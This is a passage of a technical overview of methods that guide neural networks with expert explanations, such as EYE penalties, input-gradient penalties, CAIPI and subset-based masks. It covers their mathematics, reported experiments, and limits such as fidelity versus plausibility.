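A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The error of the network $f = w_2w_1x$, as a function of its weights, is not convex even without a penalty. If the outcome is $y = x$, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero error. At the point halfway between them, (0, 0), the network always predicts 0, so its error is 1 when $x$ is scaled to a variance of 1.

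A penalty can add traps. With a penalty of $|w_1|$, training minimises

$$(w_1w_2 - 1)^2 + |w_1| .$$

At $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, this equals 1. Increasing $w_1$ by a small $\varepsilon$ reduces the error by about $0.8\,\varepsilon$ but increases the penalty by $\varepsilon$, so no small step lowers the total. At this point the network's output does not depend on $x$, although $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$ would bring the total down to 0.1. In a convex problem, training can't get stuck at a bad local minimum like this.

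Some of the theory for the EYE penalty depends on that. One example is the result that strongly correlated listed features get similar weights. At the solution, the pull of the data on each listed weight balances the pull of the penalty. Subtracting this condition for one feature from that for another shows that the difference between their weights is limited by the difference between their columns times the size of the model's errors. The size of the errors is at most $\lVert y\rVert_2$, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would be better.

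In a network, the gradient of the data loss also contains a factor from the later layers, which can differ between examples and which rescaling can make arbitrarily large. And a local minimum need not be better than setting every weight to zero. The bound therefore does not hold as stated.

The result for identical columns carries over better. Suppose a developer applies the EYE penalty to all the weights in a network's first layer. Moving weight from an unlisted column to its listed twin, separately for each hidden unit, lowers the penalty without changing any training prediction, so no local minimum can leave weight on the unlisted twin. The argument applies only if training reaches a minimum, and without a penalty on the later layers there may be no useful minimum to reach.

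Real features are usually only correlated, and then the result of training can depend on arbitrary choices. Zou and Tian observe that when several correlated proxies explain the outcome equally well, the strength of the penalty determines which one a network selects. Attributions computed after training can also vary considerably between equally accurate networks. Zou and Tian therefore average the size of each feature's first-layer weights over many strengths and shapes of the penalty. A guided network that agrees well with the expert after one training run may likewise not do so after the next, so a developer would have to check each trained copy.

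### Columns that no expert can list

A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 input values. Wang's bird expert can say "red beak" but can't list the pixels that show it. Even a patient expert couldn't sort the pixels into one list of relevant and irrelevant ones that would be right for the whole collection, because the beak is in a different place in each photograph, and a pixel that shows the beak in one may show the sky in another.

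A separate mask for each photograph avoids that problem, but someone has to draw all the masks. A mask also shows only where the evidence is. If the expert marks the beak because it is red, a network that relies on the beak's shape also satisfies the mask.

This difficulty comes from the data, so a linear classifier of pixels would have it too. A deep network that predicts infections from a hospital table avoids it because doctors can name the table's columns. Wang therefore gives two separate limitations of the EYE work: many models are nonlinear, and experts can't express all their knowledge as a yes or no for each input feature.

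### What exactly was limited to linear models

The definition of credibility in *Learning Credible Models* begins "A linear model is credible if", and it has no counterpart for networks. The EYE penalty itself is a formula for a vector with one weight per feature. Anyone can apply it to another vector, but the result is useful only if the entries of that vector measure reliance on the features. The properties that Wang and colleagues prove differ in how much they require:

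| Property of the EYE penalty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It is a norm with no extra parameter, and L1 and the L2 norm are special cases | Any vector of weights |
| An unlisted column with an identical listed twin gets no weight | Columns that enter the model only through weighted sums, and training that reaches a minimum |
| If all features are uncorrelated, unlisted ones with small effects get weights of exactly zero | A linear model with squared error |
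| Highly correlated listed features get similar weights | A linear model with squared error and standardised columns |

Wang and colleagues proved the last three only for linear regression with squared error. Their experiments used logistic regression, which is also linear until the final step, where it converts a score into a probability. They named the linear setting as a limitation and planned to extend credibility beyond it.

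The limitation applied only to the method in *Learning Credible Models*, not to the whole field. Ross and colleagues had published a penalty on the input gradients of neural networks in March 2017, eight months before that paper appeared, and the paper cites their work. Input-gradient penalties that use no expert feedback are much older, and Ross and colleagues trace them to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. *Learning Credible Models* added a precise definition of a good result and proofs that a penalty leads towards it.

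### The gradient penalty in a linear model

The two approaches are closely related. In simplified form, the gradient penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_j A_{nj}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{nj}}\right)^2,$$

where $A_{nj}$ is 1 if the expert has ruled out feature $j$ for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. In a linear model the gradient is $w_j$ on every example, so the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_j m_j\,w_j^2 ,$$

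where $m_j$ is the number of examples for which the expert ruled out feature $j$. If the expert rules out the same features every time, this is an ordinary L2 penalty on those features, and the others are free. Wang and colleagues point out this reduction in their paper. If the masks differ, the linear model can't follow them. Ruling out a feature for 10 patients in 1,000 puts pressure on its only weight, which also serves the other 990.

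The reduction is exact if $f$ is the linear score. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. In logistic regression with two classes, this gradient is $(1 - 2p)\,w_j$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. The penalty is still a sum of squared weights, but each example's contribution grows from zero when the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$) to almost its full value when the model is nearly certain.

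An L2 penalty on unlisted features breaks the tie between two identical columns when only one is listed, because putting all the weight on the listed column makes the penalty zero. It also does about as well as EYE on the earlier example, where the list mistakenly named a proxy instead of the cause. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ on the unlisted weight, the proxy gets 0.46 and the cause 0.49 at $\lambda = 0.1$, close to EYE's even split. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the weights match EYE's to two decimal places.

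According to Wang and colleagues, the main drawback of L2 is that it shrinks weights without removing them, which makes the model hard to interpret, as weighted L2 did in their PhysioNet study.

In a linear model, penalizing absolute gradients instead of squared ones would put an L1 penalty on the weights of the unlisted features. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, discusses L1 gradient penalties as an extension of the original method. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) tests an analogue of the lasso for deep networks, which applies an L1 penalty to each feature's attribution over the whole dataset. It also tests several penalties on first-layer weights.

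### Two ways out

One way to guide a deep network is to penalise its attributions for each example, recomputed during training. Rescaling the layers then does not lower the penalty, because the gradient of $w_2w_1x$ with respect to $x$ is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10. The expert can also rule out a feature for one patient and allow it for another. But training is still not convex, the penalty covers only the training examples, and the expert has to mark inputs.

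The other way is to move the penalty to a layer whose units have names and whose next step is linear. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, predict with

$$f(x) = \theta_c\cdot f_c(x) + \theta_x\cdot f_x(x),$$

where $f_c$ computes concepts that the expert considers relevant, such as "red beak", and $f_x$ is the last layer of an ordinary network. They apply the EYE penalty to the weights, with the concepts as the listed features and the outputs of $f_x$ as the unlisted ones. The networks that compute $f_c$ and $f_x$ can be as deep as necessary.

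In the training problem as written, only $\theta_c$ and $\theta_x$ vary, which makes it convex again for the usual losses. Keeping $f_x$ fixed during this step also matters because its outputs could otherwise grow tenfold while $\theta_x$ shrank to a tenth, lowering the penalty without changing what the model relies on. The proofs still assume that the whole model is linear, so the evidence for photographs has to come from experiments.

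## Penalising the input attributions of a deep network

In 2017, Ross and colleagues published the simplest method for penalising a deep network's attributions on individual examples. An expert marks the parts of an example that should not affect the answer, and training pushes the input gradient there towards zero. The method works for any model whose output is differentiable with respect to its input. Later methods measure attribution differently or require less from the expert, but most keep this basic design.

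### The input-gradient loss

Take $N$ examples with $D$ features each and $K$ possible classes, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ on example $n$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class, since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The second term is the attribution penalty, with $A_{nd} = 1$ where the expert has ruled out feature $d$ for example $n$. The third is an L2 penalty on the network's weights $\theta_i$. An example without a mask has $A_{nd} = 0$ for every feature, so it adds nothing to the second term, and the expert can mask only as many examples as time allows.

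An expert could also mark the relevant features, and training could then enlarge their gradients. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, when an example is far from the decision boundary, a small change to a relevant feature should not change the answer, so the feature's gradient should be small. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be nearer the boundary, whereas the gradient for an irrelevant feature should always be zero.

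Training updates each weight using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The attribution penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training needs a gradient of a gradient. In the small network $f = w_2w_1x$, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $w_2w_1$. If the penalty is the square of this gradient, $(w_2w_1)^2$, the update of $w_1$ uses the derivative $2w_1w_2^2$. In a large network, the software runs the example forward, runs backward to the input to get the gradient, computes the penalty, and then runs backward through both earlier passes, so it has to keep the intermediate results of both in memory. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Interpretations are Useful* that this takes more than twice the memory of normal training.

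Computing an input gradient still takes much less time than some alternatives. LIME, a popular explanation method, makes many altered copies of an example and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on them. On small images of digits, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation and 0.000045 seconds for one input gradient. An attribution penalty needs a new explanation of every masked example each time training uses that example, so LIME is too slow.

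### Where the penalty is strong and where it vanishes

The penalty acts on log-probabilities, so the factor $1-2p$ from logistic regression also appears in a deep network and determines which examples the penalty affects. With two classes, the network computes a score $z$ and turns it into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the first class. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

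$$\frac{d}{dz}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} - \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = 1 - 2p .$$

The penalised quantity for feature $d$ is therefore $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x_d$. If the penalty acted on the gradient of the probability itself, the quantity would be $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x_d$. The two factors behave in opposite ways:

| Score $z$ | Probability $p$ | Factor for log-probabilities, $\lvert 1-2p\rvert$ | Factor for the probability, $p(1-p)$ |
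|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

A well-trained network is confident about most of its training examples, so a penalty on the gradient of $p$ would barely affect those examples, even if the score depended entirely on a shortcut. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and this is a likely reason they did.

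The choice also makes the penalty zero when $p = 0.5$, no matter what evidence the network uses. Training can thus lower the penalty either by making the score depend less on the masked feature or by making the network less sure of its answer. The cross-entropy discourages the second, but only while $\lambda_1$ is moderate. When $\lambda_1$ was too high, the network did no better than random guessing.

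The blind spot is smaller with more classes. The penalised quantity becomes $\sum_k (1-Kp_k)\,\partial z_k/\partial x_d$, which is guaranteed to be zero only if all $K$ classes are equally likely. If a network splits most of its probability between two of ten digits, the penalty generally still applies.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues first tested the loss on colour images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class neither was true, so a network could use either rule to tell the classes apart. Without guidance, a network with two hidden layers learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the top-row rule. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and numbers of masks, it used a mixture of both.

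The switch took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch included some. Batches had 256 images, so if 50 masked examples were spread at random over some 20,000 images, about half of the batches would contain none, and those updates would not use the expert's feedback.

Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance. But penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

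A second test, Decoy MNIST, used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without guidance, the network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in testing. With a gradient penalty on the squares, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on the original digits. Rieger and colleagues later repeated the test with a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

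The penalty also worked on tabular data. Ross and colleagues added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that the flower measurements helped predict the diagnosis. A network trained without the penalty had an average test accuracy of 92%, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were missing. A network trained with a penalty on the flower columns was almost equally accurate with and without them.

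These conditions were favourable, since each shortcut occupied known positions and the masks covered all of it. Choosing $\lambda_1$ is a harder problem. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but here the validation data contain the same shortcut, so this method would lead them to use no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

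### Finding another explanation

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what to mask. Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks that rely on different evidence and letting an expert choose among them. The procedure, find-another-explanation, has four steps:

1. Train a network without masks.
2. In each training example, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, for instance those at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one.
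3. Train a new network with a penalty on the masked inputs.
4. Add the inputs with the largest gradients in the new network to the masks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to use and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on the original digits, but some of the last networks went back to using the grey squares. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from one network to the next and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable.

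The order in which the networks are trained does not show which one is right. If the first network had recognised digits by their shape, the procedure would have pushed the second towards the squares. The procedure is useful because the expert only has to judge finished models, as the doctors did in the pneumonia project.

### What an input gradient can miss

A gradient describes only what happens when an input changes slightly. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ for $x \ge 0$, so its output rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. A gradient penalty can't detect reliance on a saturated feature, so training could in principle satisfy the penalty by saturating a shortcut instead of dropping it.

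Integrated gradients avoid this. With a reference of 0, the average slope in the example is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. But an accurate average takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per example, and someone has to choose the reference. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* solves both problems with expected gradients,

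$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where the reference $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. One random draw per example is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over many training steps, so each step needs only one additional gradient computation.

The penalties in the same work can also express relations between features, such as "neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions", so nobody has to decide whether a particular feature is relevant. In one experiment, networks used the activity of a patient's genes to predict how the patient's leukaemia cells would respond to a drug. A penalty that favoured similar attributions for genes known to interact improved the predictions. A penalty based on a random network of gene interactions did not, so the benefit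 came from the known interactions and not merely from smoothing. Applying the same penalty to ordinary gradients brought no significant improvement.

On photographs, the neighbouring-pixels penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered it from 93% to 85% on clean images.

### Groups of pixels and missing sentences

Some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the right evidence. For example, if every digit has its own colour in training, the same pixels show both colour and shape, and no mask can separate the two. Rieger and colleagues handle this case with contextual decomposition, which computes the contribution of a group of features. It splits the input into the chosen group and everything else, then passes the two parts separately through each layer, so that the network's final score is the sum of two contributions. The calculation happens during the forward pass and needs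 no gradient of a gradient.

For the coloured digits, they penalised the contributions of single pixels, since a pixel on its own shows a colour but no shape. The colours were inverted in the test images. The new penalty, which uses contextual decomposition, raised accuracy from 0.2% without guidance to 31.0%, and was the only method to beat random guessing. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the input-gradient penalty and reached 10%, the level of random guessing, with expected gradients.

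They also tested the method on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones did, so a patch always meant that the lesion was benign. An image-processing program found the patches, so experts didn't have to mark them. The table gives results on test photographs without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

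| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the photographs that had patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The improvement is real but small, and discarding the affected photographs achieved about half of it. The poor result for the gradient penalty is hard to interpret because the penalty used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches and a low learning rate, and could not try many settings. They left out expected gradients because they considered it too slow. The developers of expected gradients reply that errors in Rieger and colleagues' version of their method caused the speed difference, and that their method is often the faster of the two.

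An attribution penalty can also increase a feature's importance. In a model of whether defendants would reoffend, Rieger and colleagues raised the importance of race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants whom the model wrongly rated as high-risk fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the model instead resulted in shares of 44% and 23%.

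With text, one can measure a contribution by deleting something and seeing how far the prediction moves. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, did this with phrases and sentences, using the movie reviews and rationales of Zaidan and colleagues. Their loss has three additional parts:

- A penalty on the contributions of text outside the rationale.
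- A reward for losing confidence once the rationale is gone, much like the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues, and for spreading the remaining contributions evenly.
- For reviews without a rationale, a penalty on all contributions, so that only a few sentences count.

They then tested the networks on 200 held-out reviews and on 50,000 reviews from another dataset. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with the rationales added to the training data as short reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent.

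| Network | Held-out, ordinary | Held-out, guided | Other dataset, ordinary | Other dataset, rationales as reviews | Other dataset, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.7 | 93.8 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 93.2 | 94.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| Self-attention | 94.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 |

The guided networks did better than the unguided ones on the other dataset, but not on the held-out reviews. The gains were small compared with the drop of about 20 points between the two datasets, and not all of them came from the experts' knowledge. In the convolutional network, the third part of the loss alone, without any rationales, produced 1.4 of the 4.1 points gained.

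Du and colleagues found that 500 rationales worked about as well as 1,500. Gaps in the rationales did little harm, but accuracy on the other dataset dropped noticeably even when only 10% of the marks were wrong. Guidance also lengthened training from 2.5 to 18.1 minutes.

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) object in *Right for Better Reasons* that input gradients treat the trained model as fixed. They instead base their penalty on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data changed slightly. They report that this penalty corrects a network considerably faster than one based on input gradients, and that the network's explanations are better afterwards.

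### Boxes instead of exact masks

Drawing the outline of an object takes much longer than drawing a box around it, but a box also contains some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes are good enough, using two large collections of everyday photographs. Their energy loss is the negative of

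$$\frac{\text{positive attribution inside the box}}{\text{all positive attribution}} .$$

An older alternative, the L1 loss, compares the attribution map with the box pixel by pixel and is lowest when attribution fills the whole box evenly. If a bird takes up half of its box, the L1 loss penalises the network for ignoring the other half. The energy loss lets the network use any part of the box. Its drawback is that it does not penalise attribution to background inside the box, but in practice the networks trained with it concentrated more on the object than those trained with L1.

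The expert needed to do little annotation. In one collection, training with boxes on only 25 photographs (1% of the training set) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while the classification score (F1) fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes on all of them. The boxes also didn't need to be precise with the energy loss, whose results barely changed when Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%. Results with L1 became clearly worse under the same change.

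Guidance usually reduced accuracy on these collections. This is to be expected, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. If bicycles tend to appear with people in both sets, a network that ignores the people loses a useful clue.

To test whether guidance helps when a clue from training stops being reliable, they used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images. Every training image shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water, but in the test images each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on the hardest group, water birds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2% with the energy loss and to 69.5% with L1. Even with the energy loss, the network misclassified 44% of the water birds on land, so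 a few boxes reduced its reliance on the background but did not eliminate it.

Applying the penalty to a middle layer instead of the input made training 1.7 times as fast and improved where the attribution fell about as much as penalising the input did.

### Corrections as new training examples

In all of these methods, the expert marks the evidence before training, but the expert can also mark it in response to what the model does. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a way to do this, called explanatory interactive learning. At each step, the learner picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation, such as a heat map. The expert supplies the correct label. If the prediction was right but relied on the wrong evidence, the expert also marks the parts that should not have counted. Experts then spend their time only on mistakes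 that the model makes.

The marks can serve as masks for an attribution penalty. CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), instead turns each correction into several new training examples, called counterexamples. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) describes the counterexamples for images as copies of the original with the irrelevant regions randomised. The copies keep the original label, which teaches the learner that those regions do not predict it. The method needs no gradients and works with any kind of learner.

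The two identical columns show how this works. Every training row has $y = x_1 = x_2$, and a user marks $x_2$ as irrelevant. CAIPI adds $c$ copies of each row with the same $y$ and $x_1$ but with random noise in place of $x_2$, scaled to the same mean and variance. The squared error, summed over a row and its copies, averages

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + c\,\bigl[(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2\bigr],$$

which is zero only at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Even one copy of each row breaks the tie.

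Counterexamples can also expose a fault that a gradient penalty on the original rows misses. The earlier network $f = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$ incurs no such penalty, but it fits the counterexamples very badly because $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ in them.

The copies can be hard to make. Shuffling a column in a table is easy, but replacing a coloured patch in a photograph with convincing skin is not, and random noise produces an image unlike any the network will process in use. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty partly because it needs no rules for making copies. The loop also depends on good explanations, which can be arbitrarily bad early in training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* therefore recommends withholding them from the user for the first few rounds.

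### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has looked for cheaper sources of advice. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses a language model in place of an expert to train a smaller model that sorts customers' requests by intent. The method gives the language model instructions and the full list of intents, hides random words of a request, records how the probability of the correct intent changes, and estimates each word's importance by linear regression. It then combines these scores with LIME scores from the language model and integrated gradients from an ordinarily trained copy of the smaller model. Training pulls the smaller model's own integrated gradients towards the combined scores.

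Showing all the intents matters because similar ones share keywords. "Alarm" is an important word in requests both to set an alarm and to check one, so stressing it doesn't help tell them apart.

The table shows accuracy in percent, first on ordinary requests and then on requests into which GPT-4o had inserted keywords of a different intent. "Own gradients" means the target consisted only of integrated gradients from the ordinarily trained copy.

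| Dataset and training data | Ordinary training | Own gradients | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64, 5 examples per intent | 75.6 / 62.4 | 77.0 / 65.8 | 79.1 / 70.6 |
| Banking77, 5 examples per intent | 74.0 / 53.8 | 79.1 / 56.6 | 78.6 / 58.1 |
| Clinc150, 5 examples per intent | 88.0 / 71.7 | 89.6 / 72.3 | 89.7 / 74.7 |
| Banking77, all examples | 92.6 / 70.3 | 93.0 / 77.9 | 93.5 / 85.0 |

The largest gain, from 70.3% to 85.0%, was on altered requests after training on all the data. However, the inserted keywords came from the method's own importance scores, so this test probably favours the method. A model's own gradients (middle column) contain no outside knowledge, yet on ordinary requests they beat the hybrid in one row, produced nearly all of its gain in another (Clinc150) and about two-fifths of it in the other two. Part of the benefit must therefore come simply from having an attribution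 target.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, rely on human masks again but change how to measure attribution. They divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set that is enough for the prediction. A set $S$ scores highly if the network still gives the correct class when it sees only $S$, and stops doing so when $S$ is missing:

$$F(S) = p(\text{correct} \mid \text{only } S) + 1 - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{all but } S).$$

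The search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most. If the first region lies outside the object a person has marked, training lowers that region's score. If a later region lies outside, training penalises only what it adds to the score. Training does not penalise background regions that the search never picks, whereas Ross and colleagues' loss applies to every masked pixel. The search runs only on every tenth training step, and only on examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently.

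Their comparison is also relevant to CAIPI's idea, because it includes two controls that use the same masks only to alter the images. One control removes the background at random, and the other replaces it with the background from another photograph. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, and gives the better of the two controls in each row.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Input-gradient penalty | Altered backgrounds (better of two) | Subset-based penalty |
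|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 73.1 |

The new penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning and the input-gradient penalty in every row, though sometimes by very little. It did better than altered backgrounds in three rows and worse in the other three. Its average over the six rows was 68.6%, compared with 67.6% and 67.4% for the two controls. Most of the benefit of a mask therefore seems to be available without an attribution penalty, but altered backgrounds are less dependable, since they sometimes made a network worse than fine-tuning did.

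Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an AI agent that operates Android phones, using a box around the correct button as the mask. The agent clicked correctly in 89.2% of test tasks, compared with 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% with altered screenshots and 87.7% with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean the new method got three more tasks right than ordinary fine-tuning and one more than reinforcement learning.

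Better agreement with the masks did not always come with better accuracy. For ViT on ImageNet-S, two older heat-map penalties raised the share of images whose attribution fell on the marked object from 87% to 91%, but accuracy dropped from 79% to 70% with one and 71% with the other. Chen and colleagues caution that even when both measures improve, as with their own method, the overlap does not prove that the network bases its decisions on the object.

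## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected decision

The case for attribution penalties is a short argument:

1. Attributions show what drives a network's predictions.
2. The penalty moves the attributions off the shortcut and onto the evidence that the expert marked.
3. So the network now relies on that evidence, and its accuracy will hold up when the shortcut stops working.

It is easy to check whether training has corrected the explanation by comparing heat maps with the expert's masks. It is harder to check whether the explanation still reflects how the network makes decisions after training, because an attribution method may describe ordinary networks well but fail on a network that has been trained towards particular attributions.

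Fidelity tests the first step by measuring how well an explanation matches what drives the prediction. Plausibility tests the second by measuring how well the explanation matches the expert's rationale. Robustness tests the conclusion, and here it means accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Suppose a network recognises benign skin lesions by a coloured patch, and its heat map highlights the patch. The explanation has high fidelity and low plausibility, and the network is not robust. If a penalty moved the heat map to the lesion while the network kept using the patch, plausibility would rise, fidelity would fall and robustness would stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of attribution methods, warns that scoring an explanation by its overlap with a human-annotated mask confuses plausibility with fidelity, since an unfaithful explanation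 can still match the mask perfectly.

### Satisfying the penalty while keeping the shortcut

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every score can therefore change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions or the loss.

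Suppose a shortcut $s$ equals 1 in every training image of class A and −1 in every training image of class B. The first network below scores class A as $5s$ and class B as 0. The second subtracts $5\max(s, 0)$ from both scores.

| Training image | First network, scores for A and B | Second network, scores for A and B | Probability of the correct class (both) | Gradient of the correct score, first | Gradient of the correct score, second |
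|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($s = 1$) | 5 and 0 | 0 and −5 | 0.993 | 5 | 0 |
| B ($s = -1$) | −5 and 0 | −5 and 0 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every possible input, and both rely only on the shortcut. Yet a penalty on the gradient of the correct class's score would be zero for the second network. Ross and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it uses log-probabilities, which don't change when all scores shift by the same amount, but many heat maps use a class score.

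Their penalty still covers only the training points, which is the gap shown earlier with the network $f = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on two features, one of them a shortcut, with a gradient penalty on the shortcut. Small changes in the shortcut near any training point had almost no effect on the answer, but the decision boundary curved between the points, so larger changes could still affect it. A strong L2 penalty on the weights straightened the boundary. For a simpler kind of model, Heo and colleagues prove that some dependence on the shortcut remains even when the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, unless the model is very smooth. But smoothing also weakens the model's response to the right evidence.

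Their experiments include an example of this side effect. In their version of Decoy MNIST, half of each image is a digit and the other half is a decoy that reveals the label. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. A network trained by another method had a decoy gradient of 6.7, nearly 3,000 times larger, but only a twentieth of its digit gradient. On the digit that each method handled worst, accuracy was about the same (46.2% and 47.6%).

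### A controlled test with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured plausibility, fidelity and robustness in the same networks. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard image collection, onto small photographs from another collection, CIFAR-10. The network had to identify the clothing, which came in ten classes. They planted one of three shortcuts:

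- a coloured square in the upper-left corner;
- a background whose subject went with the class of clothing;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

In three versions of the 20,000-image training set, the shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, compared with 10% by chance. A fourth version had no shortcut. One test set kept the shortcut as it was in training, and another assigned it at random. The rationale was the outline of the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and fine-tuned a transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on a large image collection.

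They compared four training objectives that *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) had combined for a different task. Two constrain input gradients. "Invariance" penalises attribution outside the object, and "alignment" rewards a heat map that resembles the mask. The other two are forms of rationale-based augmentation, which, like CAIPI, uses the expert's marks to alter training images rather than constrain attributions. "Sufficiency" also trains the network on copies that show the object against a plain background of average colour. "Uncertainty" covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

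The attribution constraints raised importance mass, the share of all attribution that falls on the object, by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 for augmentation. Even these gains are probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the best of several guidance strengths for each setting by accuracy on that same test set. A developer who didn't know what the shortcut was would not have such a test set.

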